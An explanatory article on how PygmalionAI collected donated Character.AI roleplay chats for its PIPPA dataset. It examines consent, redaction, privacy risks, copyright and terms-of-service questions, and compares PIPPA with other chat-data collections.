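# PygmalionAI's donated roleplay chats: collection, consent, provenance and effect on the models

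## How the chats were gathered and prepared

PygmalionAI is a volunteer project that began in December 2022 and trained language models that anyone could download for roleplay chat. Much of its early training data came from users of Character.AI, a commercial chatbot site, who saved their own conversations and gave the files to the project. In August 2023, PygmalionAI released part of this collection as a public dataset called PIPPA (Personal Interaction Pairs between People and AI).

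### Character.AI and its discontents

On Character.AI, users write characters for a chatbot to play, and other users chat with them. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped create the LaMDA chatbot project at Google, founded the site, which opened to the public on 16 September 2022, according to Know Your Meme. It had 65 million visits in January 2023, up from fewer than 10,000 several months earlier, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced that it had entered bankruptcy proceedings and was seeking a buyer, with the site still running. Its users' chat logs are among the assets for sale. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a $10 million bid for the data.

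A character on the site consists mostly of text. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) describes four fields that a creator can fill in: a short description used as a subtitle, a greeting that opens the chat, a long description of up to 500 characters, and a free-form field of up to 32,000 characters that can include sample dialogue. The description and sample dialogue make up the character definition, which the language model uses to play the character, improvising whatever the definition leaves out.

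Character.AI cracked down on racier chats not long after launch, according to Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*. A company spokesperson told 404 Media that pornographic content "won't be supported at any point in the future". Some users left to build their own services. The founder of Chub AI, a largely unrestricted rival that launched in March 2023, told Weiss and Sternlicht that Character.AI's rules had spurred him to build it.

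PygmalionAI grew out of the same frustration a few months earlier. In its *Pygmalion Guide and FAQ*, first posted on 21 December 2022, the founders describe themselves as users of /vt/ and /g/ (the virtual-YouTuber and technology boards of the anonymous forum 4chan) who had been "deprived of freedom by other chatbot services". They don't name Character.AI there, but they built their collection tool for that site. The tool's developer, known as 0x000011b or 11b, also wrote the early code for preparing data and training models. 11b's code repository starts on 17 December 2022, and by 25 December it had an update for models based on Character.AI data.

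### Why a small project needed other people's chats

A base model is a language model trained on general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of text, which shifts the model's predictions towards text of that kind. An early version of Pygmalion-AI's *Project Roadmap* explained it to newcomers as feeding the model "data similar to what you want it to generate".

Training a base model from scratch was far beyond what a group of volunteers could do, so they fine-tuned one of the smallest models in OPT, a family that Meta had made available to researchers. It had 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The next step was a version with 1.3 billion, for which they expected to rent hardware and needed more good data. They hoped "the contributed CAI logs" would supply most of that data.

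*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023), the paper that accompanied the dataset, argues that a small base model depends especially heavily on a large body of roleplay text, and that good dialogue data was scarce in December 2022. There was plenty of dialogue in general, but the project lacked dialogue in the right form. Everyday conversation sets such as DailyDialog have no personas, film scripts rely on what the viewer can see, and collections from Reddit are huge but consist mostly of short, casual exchanges. The closest match was LIGHT, a research dataset in which paid or volunteer participants played characters in a text-adventure fantasy world. ParlAI lists 11,000 episodes in it, with 1,755 character types and 663 locations, but LIGHT covers only that one world.

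A Character.AI log had everything the project wanted: a character description, an opening scene, and an exchange in which one side stayed more or less in the role. A commercial model had written that side, presumably one much stronger than any the volunteers could train. The project wanted an unfiltered chatbot, but the logs came from a filtered site, so most of Character.AI's replies in them had probably already passed the filter.

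### From the browser to the project's server

Contributors collected the chats with a userscript, a small program that a user adds to the browser and that runs on a chosen website. *Training data*, a page of instructions for contributors from 11 January 2023, tells them in one line to install the script, follow its instructions, download the files and put them on the upload site. The script extracted the conversation and the character definition, and the files were in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

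According to the later version of Pygmalion-AI's *Project Roadmap*, the script used at this first step could "anonymize and dump" a user's chats, though the developers don't specify there what it removed. The placeholder that replaces the human user's name in PIPPA's messages and character definitions may come from this step. A script can easily replace an account name, but it is much harder to catch a real name or home town that somebody typed during a conversation.

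For "the privacy/intimacy stuff", the instructions page links to a separate guide, "chatlog-dumping", which contributors are urged to read in full. The page itself contains no privacy advice, and a contributor could get from the script to the upload site using only the one-line version.

When contributors submitted a log, they could keep it out of the public release. The public logs became PIPPA. Gosling and Dale give no figure for the withheld logs, so PIPPA's size is only a lower bound on what the project collected.

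Before the release, PygmalionAI scanned the public logs for personal identifiers and removed or altered what it found. Gosling and Dale call these scans comprehensive, but they don't name a tool, list the types of identifier or report the number of removals. They warn that some personal information may remain. They describe scans of the public logs only, and the paper doesn't indicate that the withheld logs, presumably the more private ones, were also scanned.

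Gosling and Dale also write that they did not exhaustively validate the submissions, because the effort was large and community-driven, and that the dataset may therefore contain uneven or inappropriate material. Anyone can edit a JSON file before uploading it, but the paper doesn't discuss this risk or describe any step that compared uploads with the original chats. Fake logs were probably rare, because contributors had little to gain from them, but the belief that PIPPA records real chats still depends largely on trusting the contributors.

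### Turning raw text into training text

Saved chats need preparation before a model can be trained on them. *11b's /wAIfu/ Toolbox* (11b, 2022) describes the work as a loop of building a dataset, fine-tuning a model on it, trying out the model to find problems, and adjusting the dataset.

The toolbox built the training data in two stages. First, pieces of code called datasets fetched the raw material, for example by downloading an archive and reading a file inside it. Then others called modules turned that material into plain text. A script joined the output of all the modules into one training file and named it after the code version and settings used, so that 11b could later work out how each file was made. 11b modelled the modules on the papers behind BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and LaMDA, which Character.AI's founders had worked on at Google.

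The worked example in 11b's documentation comes from LIGHT. It opens with a block of context describing a castle watchtower with an observatory, an alarm horn and a soldier present. The dialogue follows with one line per turn, each starting with the speaker's name, and puts gestures such as a nod or a sigh between asterisks. A court wizard wants a quiet night with the stars, complains that the horn looks dented, and ends up fighting the soldier. A model that has seen enough text in this layout learns to write the next speaker's line from a context and a few named lines, which is most of what a roleplay chatbot has to do.

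A Character.AI log fits the same format, with the character definition in place of the watchtower. On 24 December 2022, 11b fixed a conversion bug that had swapped the labels on human and chatbot messages. A model trained on the mislabelled text would learn to write the user's messages instead of the chatbot's.

PIPPA's later users have to do a similar conversion themselves. Gosling and Dale warn them not to feed the dataset to a model as it is. They suggest replacing the placeholders for the user and for the invented users in the sample dialogues with random names, and the placeholder for the character with the character's name. Another marker shows where one sample dialogue ends and the next may begin.

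### What PIPPA contains

Gosling and Dale count 25,940 conversations with 1,254 distinct characters, and "1,049,015 dialogue sessions". The last label must be a slip. Dividing 1,049,015 by 25,940 gives 40.44, almost exactly the mean conversation length of 40.41 turns that they report, and their abstract refers to over a million utterances. So the figure counts messages. (The leftover difference amounts to fewer than 800 messages, and the paper doesn't account for it.)

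The conversations vary widely in length, with a median of 10 turns and a standard deviation of 145. The longest runs to 11,491 turns, about 1.1% of all the messages in the dataset. Half of the conversations (12,970) have at most 10 turns each, so together they hold at most 129,700 messages, or about 12% of the total. The longer half supplies the other 88% or more. Anyone who trains a model on all of PIPPA is therefore training mostly on long sessions, and so on the habits of the people who like them. That could be quite a small group, but Gosling and Dale don't report how many people contributed.

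The PIPPA paper reports that the chatbot's messages tend to be longer than the human ones, and suggests that Character.AI may have trained its model on good roleplay writing. The paper's subtitle calls the dataset "partially synthetic", meaning that a machine wrote part of it. If the two sides took roughly equal numbers of turns, the machine probably wrote well over half of the words.

Character.AI users could discard a reply and ask for another, so they also had some say in which replies were kept. The sample record that Gosling and Dale print has only one reply at each turn. If the other records look the same, the logs contain the replies that users settled for, a mild form of quality control.

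That sample record begins with the submission time, stored in milliseconds, which converts to 27 January 2023. This dates only the upload, because Character.AI did not provide the time of the conversation. The record then lists the categories the character's creator chose, including "Games" and "Image Generating", followed by an identifier for the character and its name, "The Winter RPG". In its greeting, the character places the user in a frozen wasteland with a backpack, a knife and an empty stomach, within sight of a smoking campsite, and asks what they do now.

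The character definition takes up two fields. One repeats the greeting and adds a sample dialogue in which an invented user asks what is in the inventory. The other describes the setting, a planet that a weapon from a world war has turned into a snowy desert. (Gosling and Dale's formatting notes place the sample dialogues in the description field, but in the printed record they sit in the definitions field, so anyone writing code for the dataset should check both.)

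The messages come last, each with a flag for whether a human wrote it. The first message repeats the greeting. The contributor then approaches the campfire in a five-word message, and Character.AI's model replies with a paragraph about three freezing strangers and a choice to make. Those five words are all that the contributor wrote as part of the chat in the printed record. The rest came from the character's creator or from Character.AI's model. The record has no field for the contributor's identity, which helps with anonymity but also means that nobody can group one person's logs from the record alone.

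### How far the sample differs from the site

The most common category labels in PIPPA are anime, fantasy and action. Gosling and Dale attribute this to their community, which had many anime fans and a strong interest in roleplay.

That is probably only part of the explanation, because Character.AI as a whole also leans towards anime. Lee and Joseph collected about 3 million characters from the site between July 2024 and January 2025 and analysed 2,135,118 greetings in English. They looked for names that belong to a fandom, meaning a fictional universe or a following around real people. They found that 25.5% of the characters belonged to one on a strict test and 53.8% on a loose test. Anime was the most used type of fandom. Animated series, including anime, made up 39% of all interactions with the fandom characters, compared with 17% for video games. A random sample from the site would very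 likely have included a lot of anime too.

It is hard to tell from these numbers how much further PIPPA leans. Its categories are labels creators picked, and a character can have several labels or none, whereas Lee and Joseph inferred fandoms from names and weighted them by use. Their data is also about two years newer. It isn't a random sample of the site either, because they started from creators featured on the front page, followed the accounts those creators followed, and took at most five characters from each person.

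The comparison is more useful for what PIPPA's labels can't show. Lee and Joseph found many greetings built on romantic drama, such as toxic relationships and arranged marriages, and others that offered emotional support. A label like "Action" gives little idea of whether a chat included either. They also found that only 33% of characters had a long description and 4% had anything in the larger definition field. The sample record in PIPPA has both. Contributors may have preferred the more carefully written characters, though Gosling and Dale don't report how many of the 1,254 characters had a full definition.

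Letting donors choose which chats to make public probably skewed the public logs too. Donors who held some chats back were most likely to hold back the intimate ones, so the chats in PIPPA are probably tamer than the full donated collection.

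## Was the contributors' permission enough?

PygmalionAI had a better claim to its chats than most people who collect text for training. It is hard to export and upload a chat by accident, so nearly all contributors must have known they were giving chats to a chatbot project. They could also mark a log as private. Gosling and Dale write that they were not obliged to remove personal identifiers from the public logs but did so as a "moral imperative".

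The project also put up with some abuse to protect privacy. In *Training dataset?*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that closed in April 2023, sweetamino asked whether the training data was available. Other users accused the developers of hoarding it to keep rivals away. 11b, the main developer, replied that the data still contained personal details and that releasing it publicly in that state would be irresponsible. 11b also rejected selling it, because people had given it for free. PIPPA came out about four months later.

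Critics can point out that people wrote these chats for a chatbot and nobody else, and that some of them are intimate. The contributors were anonymous, and neither the paper nor the thread mentions an age check. According to Harrison Dupré's report on the bankruptcy sale, Character.AI's logs include a great deal of data from children, so some contributors may well have been minors. Friends or partners named in a chat had no say in whether it was donated. Nobody can take back a file once it is published, and 11b recognised that "there's no going back from that".

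### Opting out or opting in

Gosling and Dale write that the submission process let users "opt out" of the public release, but in the next sentence they say that PIPPA contains only logs whose contributors had "explicitly granted permission". If a contributor didn't notice the question, the project would publish their logs under an opt-out but keep them private if it required explicit permission.

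Many contributors seem to have made their chats public by mistake. In sweetamino's thread, a user called Merry reported putting a roleplay in the public set by mistake because the upload page had the public option selected by default. 11b didn't dispute this, and was "very certain" that a significant portion of contributors had done the same. In the same thread, Tear Gosling, the paper's co-author, quoted the public option as a statement of consent to public release. So both phrases in the paper may be sincere, because the form did contain an explicit statement of permission, but it was apparently already selected when the page loaded.

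Merry suggested making "private" the default. By then the change would have had little effect, because changes to Character.AI's site had broken the script and 11b was no longer adding new logs. 11b also didn't want to start the collection again. The data agreement was only a couple of sentences long, and 11b didn't think everyone else's contributions should be held back because some people hadn't read it.

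The complaint about careless readers is fair, but a log from someone who wanted it published still carries the same mark as one from someone who never saw the option. The project presumably had no way to contact anonymous contributors and ask again.

On the present evidence, "opt out" is accurate, but "explicitly granted permission" is an overstatement. A dated copy of the upload form would resolve most of the remaining questions by showing whether the public option was preselected from December 2022 or only when Merry looked, and what information the agreement gave people about training and publication.

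### What "private" meant

Logs marked private were left out of PIPPA but were almost certainly still used to train the models. Tear Gosling said in the thread that private data was "used only for us", and the project used chats to train models. The thread began with a question about the training data, and Gosling replied that the project would release only a portion of the community's contributions. These statements don't show which withheld logs went into which model.

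PygmalionAI let anyone download its models. As Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust No Bot*, language models tend to memorise some of their training text, so a determined user might be able to extract passages from a withheld log. The risk for any single log is probably low, though Gosling and Dale report no test of it. Still, a contributor who chose "private" and expected the text never to leave the project was relying on the models not to have memorised it.

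Gosling also noted that the public section held more data than the private one. If it held more messages too, and PIPPA includes nearly all of the public section, the whole collection came to less than about 2.1 million messages.

Some of the data had already left the project by April 2023. 11b mentioned giving the dataset to 11 people who said they would train models on it, none of whom had released anything. 11b didn't say whether this included the private logs. If it did, sharing them broke the promise that only the project would use them. Even if it didn't, the recipients may have received personal details that 11b was still trying to remove from the public logs.

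### What redaction left behind

Contributors were told that the script would remove their username, display name, email address and similar details. 11b admitted that it had missed many cases. Some contributors found personal details in their own files and asked 11b to take their logs out of the public set. Contributors had uploaded their chats on the understanding that they would be redacted, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of redaction as something the project did purely out of conscience.

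11b described the second attempt as a trade-off between a strict filter, which would spoil the text for training, and a loose one, which would let identifiers through. Roleplay makes this trade-off unusually hard. Mireshghallah and colleagues analysed a sample of 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's curators had already run an automated tool to remove identifiers, but a second detector still found some in over 70% of the queries, mostly names of people and organisations.

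The detector flagged a person's name in 89% of the role-playing conversations, but a detector can't easily tell a user's colleague from a fictional character. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many real people WildChat exposes. It does expose some, since one of the flagged strings was a real passport number.

Detectors also miss what people might most want to hide, such as a sexual preference, because they look for identifiers like names, numbers and addresses. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic, such as sex or drug use, that falls outside the usual categories of identifier. They classed 6.3% of the conversations as sexual or erotic.

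Chats on Character.AI are probably much more intimate than that. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of the site in the United States, 237 of whom donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68.0% of the sessions, and 80.3% included requests for emotional or social support. Among the conversations in which people disclosed the most about themselves, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. These donors chose which chats to hand over, and there is no reason to think they gave only the harmless ones.

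Because the public option was preselected, contributors who didn't notice it may also have let intimate chats into PIPPA.

Long chats carry extra risk. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) examined 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. They judged that 8% posed a privacy risk, far below WildChat's 70%, because they looked for harmful disclosures rather than every name. The rate was 20% among conversations longer than 15,000 characters, and 60% of the disclosures in those came in the last quarter. Most of PIPPA's messages come from long sessions. The researchers also found that users often named other people, and that a name next to a location or job is enough to find someone with a simple web search.

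PIPPA's records contain two further clues to a contributor's identity. The character identifier can lead to a page on Character.AI, and so perhaps to the account of the character's creator, who may also be the contributor. The other clue is the exact submission time. Several uploads within a few seconds suggest a single contributor, and if someone announced an upload in a public chat room, the time of that message could be matched to the record. Neither clue identifies anyone on its own. The project would have lost very little by dropping or rounding the times.

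In 2023 an attacker would have had to search the chats by hand for whatever the project's scans had missed, but language models have since made that search cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a web-searching model partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists. The model named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In their tests on online profiles, each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

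Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people, so that they could check every answer. The best models identified just under half of the subjects. They then masked names and other specific terms in a sample of the interviews whose subjects had been identified. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of these. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

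Both experiments used interviews about people's work, which could be matched to the subjects' online presence. A contributor who typed five words in a roleplay scene about a frozen campfire is in no danger from this, but someone who told a chatbot about their job, town and divorce over hundreds of messages could be, even if a scan had removed every name.

### Taking a log back

Before the release, withdrawal could still have some effect. A contributor could ask 11b to remove a log from the public set, and several did, though 11b doesn't report in the thread how those requests ended. Even then, the log may have been impossible to remove from the 11 outside copies. Because the logs don't include contributors' names, the person asking also has to identify the log and somehow show that it is theirs, which may mean giving up some anonymity.

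Anyone has been able to download PIPPA since August 2023. Darkknight535's copy, also on Hugging Face, removes the original's formatting problems and stray characters, and its maintainer recommends it for calibrating compressed models. These models store their numbers with less precision so that they fit on smaller computers. During calibration, software runs sample text through the model to find where precision matters most, and using roleplay text should help preserve the model's skill at roleplay. A model compressed this way holds no copy of the chats, so the harm to a contributor is negligible. But few contributors can have foreseen this use, and deleting a log from PIPPA would not undo it.

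PygmalionAI has also reused the data. According to *Pygmalion-3 12B* (2024), a hosting company's summary, PIPPA was part of the training data for a model that the project released in October 2024. Most of the logs must have arrived more than a year and a half earlier. A contributor who asked for removal today could hope to have their log deleted from the official copy, and so from future downloads. That would not change copies people have already downloaded or models already trained on the log.

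### How other collections asked

Four other collections show what PygmalionAI might have done differently. *WildChat* (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their conversations. Latitude's *Dataset Publication FAQ* describes the game company's plan to publish play sessions from AI Dungeon, a text adventure. The Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues collected Character.AI chats in almost the same way PygmalionAI did. *sharetrawl*, a corpus last updated in September 2026, holds 244,484 conversations that people had already made public through share links.

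| Collection | How people agreed | Identifiers | Who can get the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPPA | Uploaded own chats; public option reportedly preselected | Script, then scans before release | Anyone |
| *WildChat* | Accepted a use and sharing agreement before chatting | Automated removal; hashed IP addresses and locations included | Public release under a licence |
| AI Dungeon (Latitude) | Switched on a setting for publication, separate from the one for improving the AI | Plan to filter addresses and phone numbers but keep names | Planned public release |
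| Stanford (Zhang and colleagues) | Informed consent, with a $20 bonus for chats | Donors could review and redact on their own computers | The study's authors |
| *sharetrawl* | No request to the people in the chats | Users must promise not to identify anyone | Researchers approved by hand |

AI Dungeon's procedure is the closest to what Merry wanted. Players who let Latitude use their sessions to improve its AI had to agree separately to publication, and that second agreement covered only later sessions. Latitude also planned to filter out sexual content, which would have removed much of what PygmalionAI wanted to collect. However, switching the setting off would not withdraw sessions that a player had already cleared for publication.

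The Stanford team had approval from the university's ethics board, admitted only adults and kept the chats on secure servers. Its browser extension exported conversations as JSON files, much like 11b's script, but let donors read and redact them before anything left their computers. PygmalionAI could easily have added the same step, although checking hundreds of messages is tedious and many people would have skipped it. Only about one in five of those surveyed by the Stanford team donated, even when offered $20. Donors tended to have lower well-being and to be more willing to confide in chatbots. If PygmalionAI's contributors were similar, the people whom exposure could harm most were also the most likely to upload their chats.

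WildChat's users had to agree before they could chat, which is much clearer consent than a preselected option, but the collection still contained many personal details. Better consent would not have solved PygmalionAI's redaction problem.

*sharetrawl* is the weakest of the five on consent and the strongest on removal. Anyone in a conversation can ask for its deletion, and the maintainers then purge the dataset's history so that no earlier version keeps it. People who download the corpus must agree not to redistribute it and to delete any conversation that the maintainers later remove. The maintainers have to trust them to comply but know whom to ask, whereas nobody has a list of the people who downloaded PIPPA.

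### What European law asks

European data protection law came up publicly in late 2024 over a different dataset. Alpin Dale, PIPPA's other main author, posted two million public posts from the social network Bluesky on Hugging Face, with the stated goal of letting people "have fun". Dale did not publish the dataset under PygmalionAI's name, and nobody had donated the posts. In *Please delete my personal data*, terenceeden cited PygmalionAI's privacy policy and asked for the removal of everything from his account, since he had never given permission to collect it. The policy was a weak basis for the request because the posts hadn't come through PygmalionAI's service. The episode is also poor evidence of how the project treated its contributors, because public posts raise different questions from private chats.

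Other users objected that the dataset broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Neil Brown, a lawyer quoted in 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, said that handling the data of people in the EU doesn't by itself bring someone under the GDPR. Whether the law applies also depends on how they process the data and where they and the people concerned are. But Brown rejected the idea that personal data becomes "fair game" once somebody has made it public.

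It is hard to tell whether the law applies to PIPPA, because Gosling and Dale don't disclose where the people who ran the collection lived. The law covers organisations established in the EU, and those outside it that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Being unpaid would not exempt the collectors, because the exemption for hobbyists covers purely personal or household activity, and publicly releasing a dataset is hard to fit under that.

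If the GDPR did apply, the upload form would have trouble meeting its consent requirements. Article 9 prohibits processing data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, and the exception that best fits donated chats is explicit consent for a specified purpose. The regulation rules out pre-ticked boxes even for ordinary consent, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019. It is less clear whether a fictional love scene counts as data about the sex life of the person who typed it, but the court has read Article 9 broadly, holding in 2022 that it covers data that reveals sexual orientation only indirectly. A contributor also can't consent on behalf of a friend named in the chat.

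Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores none, because training breaks text into fragments and statistical relationships. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious in December 2024. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, which regulators have to judge case by case. PygmalionAI's models would need to be tested against that standard, especially for text from the withheld logs. Anyone who has downloaded a model can prompt it as often as they like, with no company watching for attempts to extract somebody's chats.

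## Who else had a claim on the text?

Even a contributor who read the upload form carefully could give away only their own part of the chat. In most donated chats, someone else had written the character, and Character.AI's model had written the replies.

One view is that a conversation belongs to the person who had it. The user typed one side, steered the story and threw out the replies they didn't like, so they should be able to take the result wherever they want. The EU's GDPR partly supports this by letting people obtain the personal data they have given a service and pass it to another, though only if this doesn't harm the rights of others.

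The opposing view is that a contributor can't license what somebody else wrote or cancel a promise made to Character.AI. Copyright law has long treated letters this way. The recipient owns the paper, but the writer decides whether anyone may publish the words.

### What Character.AI's terms allow

Character.AI's current terms, dated 27 August 2025, fit the first view surprisingly well. Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review of them, quotes a clause under which "as between you and Character.AI, you own all rights in that Character". Users also own their "Generated Content". In return, the company gets a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use both for any purpose. That licence is nonexclusive, so it doesn't by itself stop a user from giving the same text to someone else.

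ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content License* quotes a longer version of the clause, which lists "Character responses from your own Character or other Characters" among the things a user owns. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, later withdrew all its quotations from the document because it couldn't find them in its saved copies. The wording is still probably genuine, since it overlaps with what Terms.Law quotes.

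These ownership clauses divide rights only between the company and one user, so they don't settle claims between a contributor and the stranger who wrote the character. They are also too recent to decide the matter, because contributors uploaded their chats under whatever terms applied in late 2022 and 2023.

Terms.Law's review doesn't cover restrictions on automated extraction or on training rival models, the two that would matter most here. The developer taquanta warns users of the export tool *Character.AI to CrushOn.AI Card Exporter* that bulk-copying other creators' work breaks Character.AI's terms, but doesn't quote a clause. The warning also concerns copying other people's characters, which is rather different from a contributor saving their own chats.

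### Breach by the user, infringement by the project

If Character.AI's terms at the time prohibited extraction, a contributor who ran the userscript would have broken a contract with the company, which could have closed their account or, in theory, sued them. PygmalionAI would not have broken that contract just by receiving the file, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

The project took an active part in the collection, though, since 11b wrote the script and the project asked people to run it. American law allows a claim against someone who knowingly induces another person to break a contract. The developers had presumably also agreed to the terms themselves, since building and testing such a script is hard without an account.

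Anyone who copies protected text without permission or a legal exception infringes copyright, even if they never visited the site or agreed to anything. But the company would need to own the copyright to claim infringement, and it may not own it for most of the text in PIPPA.

A company that doesn't own the copyright can try to enforce its terms of service instead. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that federal copyright law displaced the contract claim because it was in effect a complaint about copying. Other American courts have been more willing to enforce such terms.

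In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that AI companies could enforce their restrictions. They argue that copyright mostly doesn't cover model outputs, which leaves the companies with little to license, and that bans on building competitors have an especially weak legal basis. They also note that companies had suspended some accounts for violations but had not sued for damages or an injunction.

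Gosling and Dale mention no objection from Character.AI. They also give no reason for the site changes that broke the script, and websites often change for reasons other than blocking a tool. Their paper still linked to the script's public code in August 2023, so the company had apparently not forced it offline by then. The company could have complained privately without the paper mentioning it.

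A contract claim may now be too late. The current terms require claims related to use of the site to be filed within one year. If the earlier terms had the same clause, and it binds the company as well as its users, the deadline for claims over the 2022 and 2023 exports has passed.

### Who owns what the machine wrote

Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI, do I own any of the outputs?* explains that the US Copyright Office accepts only humans as authors and treats most generative AI output as the work of the machine. In January 2025 the Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. It also rejected the idea that choosing an output makes someone its author. This weakens the argument that Character.AI users earned a claim to the replies by discarding the bad ones.

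In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that American copyright requires a human author. The case involved an image whose owner had named a machine as its only author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough. A long roleplay is a harder case because the user writes part of it. The user's messages can qualify for copyright if they are original and more than a few words long. A person who edits and arranges a conversation may also have a claim to the arrangement, but not to the machine's sentences.

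The United Kingdom's 1988 copyright act, by contrast, protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. For a Character.AI reply, that might be the company, the user or the person who wrote the character. The British government proposed dropping this protection in a consultation that opened in December 2024.

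Under American law, then, probably neither Character.AI nor the contributor held copyright in the replies. A clause that makes the user the owner of the replies can only transfer rights that exist. Terms.Law similarly warns that this ownership "may be thinner than it sounds".

The model-generated text, which makes up most of the words in PIPPA, probably has the weakest copyright protection. Copyright is much more likely to cover the text that people wrote, including the character definitions.

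### The people who wrote the characters

An author who published a character on Character.AI expected strangers to chat with it there, but publishing it did not mean agreeing to have the text behind it published elsewhere and used to train another chatbot.

Gosling and Dale did not even fill in the characters' names, "for the sake of preserving the entries as they are", so PIPPA contains the character writers' text more or less verbatim. They describe how contributors gave permission but mention no attempt to ask the character writers. Some contributors had surely written the characters they chatted with and could give permission for both the chats and the character text, but the records don't show which ones.

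The project could have asked at least some of the characters' authors for permission. PIPPA's 1,254 characters probably had no more than 1,254 authors. The project could have started with the most used characters and left out any definition whose author refused or didn't reply. Leaving out definitions would have made the dataset worse, because a model learns to follow a definition by seeing it next to the chat. It also wouldn't have removed all of the authors' text, since every conversation opens with the character's greeting, which the author also wrote.

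The strength of an author's legal claim depends on what they wrote. Copyright doesn't protect a few stock phrases, but it very likely protects a page of original description and sample dialogue. Many authors had also borrowed from other people's work, judging by the share of fandom characters that Lee and Joseph found on the site. American law doesn't protect the parts of a work that use another work unlawfully, so the author of an unlicensed anime character may have little to enforce. The studio could have its own claim against both that author and the project.

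An author's claim also depends on whether they object to training or to publication. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training a language model on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies, and the judge in the Meta case warned that better evidence of harm to the market could change the result. An author whose definition PygmalionAI only used for training would have to show why their case should be decided differently. The rulings help the project much less against an author who objects to PIPPA itself, because it offers the complete definition for anyone to download.

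### Definitions that authors had hidden

Some authors didn't want anyone else to read their definitions. *角色公开度* ("Character Visibility"), a page from a Chinese translation of Character.AI's guide for character creators, describes two settings. The first determines who can chat with a character: everyone, people with the link, or only its author. The second determines whether other people who can chat with the character can also see its definition. An author could therefore let everyone chat with a character and still keep its definition private.

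It is unclear whether the userscript could capture a hidden definition. A browser script can save only what the site sends to the browser, so it could have captured the hidden text only if Character.AI's server sent it and the page didn't display it.

İrşat advertises that another tool, *CAI Tools Legacy*, can show a character's settings even when the site hides the button for them, but adds that the "Definition can be private". This suggests that the server withheld private definitions from other users, at least by the time İrşat wrote the description. The site may have worked differently in December 2022, and 11b's script may have used another method.

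PIPPA's own fields don't settle the question either. Gosling and Dale call the definition optional, so an empty field may mean that the author wrote nothing or that the script couldn't get it. A filled field may mean that the author had made the definition visible or had donated their own chat. The script's code and a saved response from the site at the time would probably resolve this quickly.

The case is simpler for characters that only their author could chat with, because a log of such a chat almost certainly came from the author, or at least from the author's account.

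### Text that nobody donated

In January 2023 *Training data* suggested two sources of material besides chats: anime subtitles and visual novels, which are games that tell a story mostly through text and still pictures. It explained how to take the lines from one column of a subtitle file and the speakers' names from another, but warned that many files don't name the speakers properly and are useless without manual work. It also listed seven tools that might help to extract the script from a visual novel.

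The guide doesn't discuss who owned the text. Subtitles reproduce or translate a script that belongs to a studio, and a visual novel's script belongs to its writer or publisher. The guide notes that some game engines encrypt their scripts. Breaking that encryption can be unlawful in the United States even if no one trains on the text.

These were suggestions, and the guide doesn't show that anyone followed them. The program for converting subtitles was still on the guide's to-do list. Neither source appears in the list PygmalionAI published in September 2023 for Pygmalion-2, a pair of models based on Meta's Llama 2.

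Such open disclosure is unusual, and the list shows how much of the later training text came from people who had donated nothing. The full dataset had 432 million tokens (a token is often a word or part of one).

| Source | Who wrote it | Permission or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay forums, almost a quarter of the data | Forum members | None mentioned |
| An unnamed story site | Its authors | None mentioned; PygmalionAI calls the data "scraped" |
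| Part of PIPPA | Contributors, character authors, Character.AI's model | Contributors' permission only |
| Club Floyd transcripts | Game authors and players | None mentioned; publicly available |
| text_adventures.txt | Authors of text adventures | None mentioned; Latitude had used the file for AI Dungeon |
| Claude roleplay logs, a tiny share | Users and Anthropic's Claude | Users submitted them |
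| OpenOrca, most of the instruction data | GPT-4, answering existing questions | OpenAI's terms applied to whoever generated it |
| Multi-round Claude instructions | Claude, at least the answers | Anthropic's terms applied to whoever generated them |
| Airoboros | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms, as above |
| Dolly | Employees of the software company Databricks | Databricks released it under an open licence |

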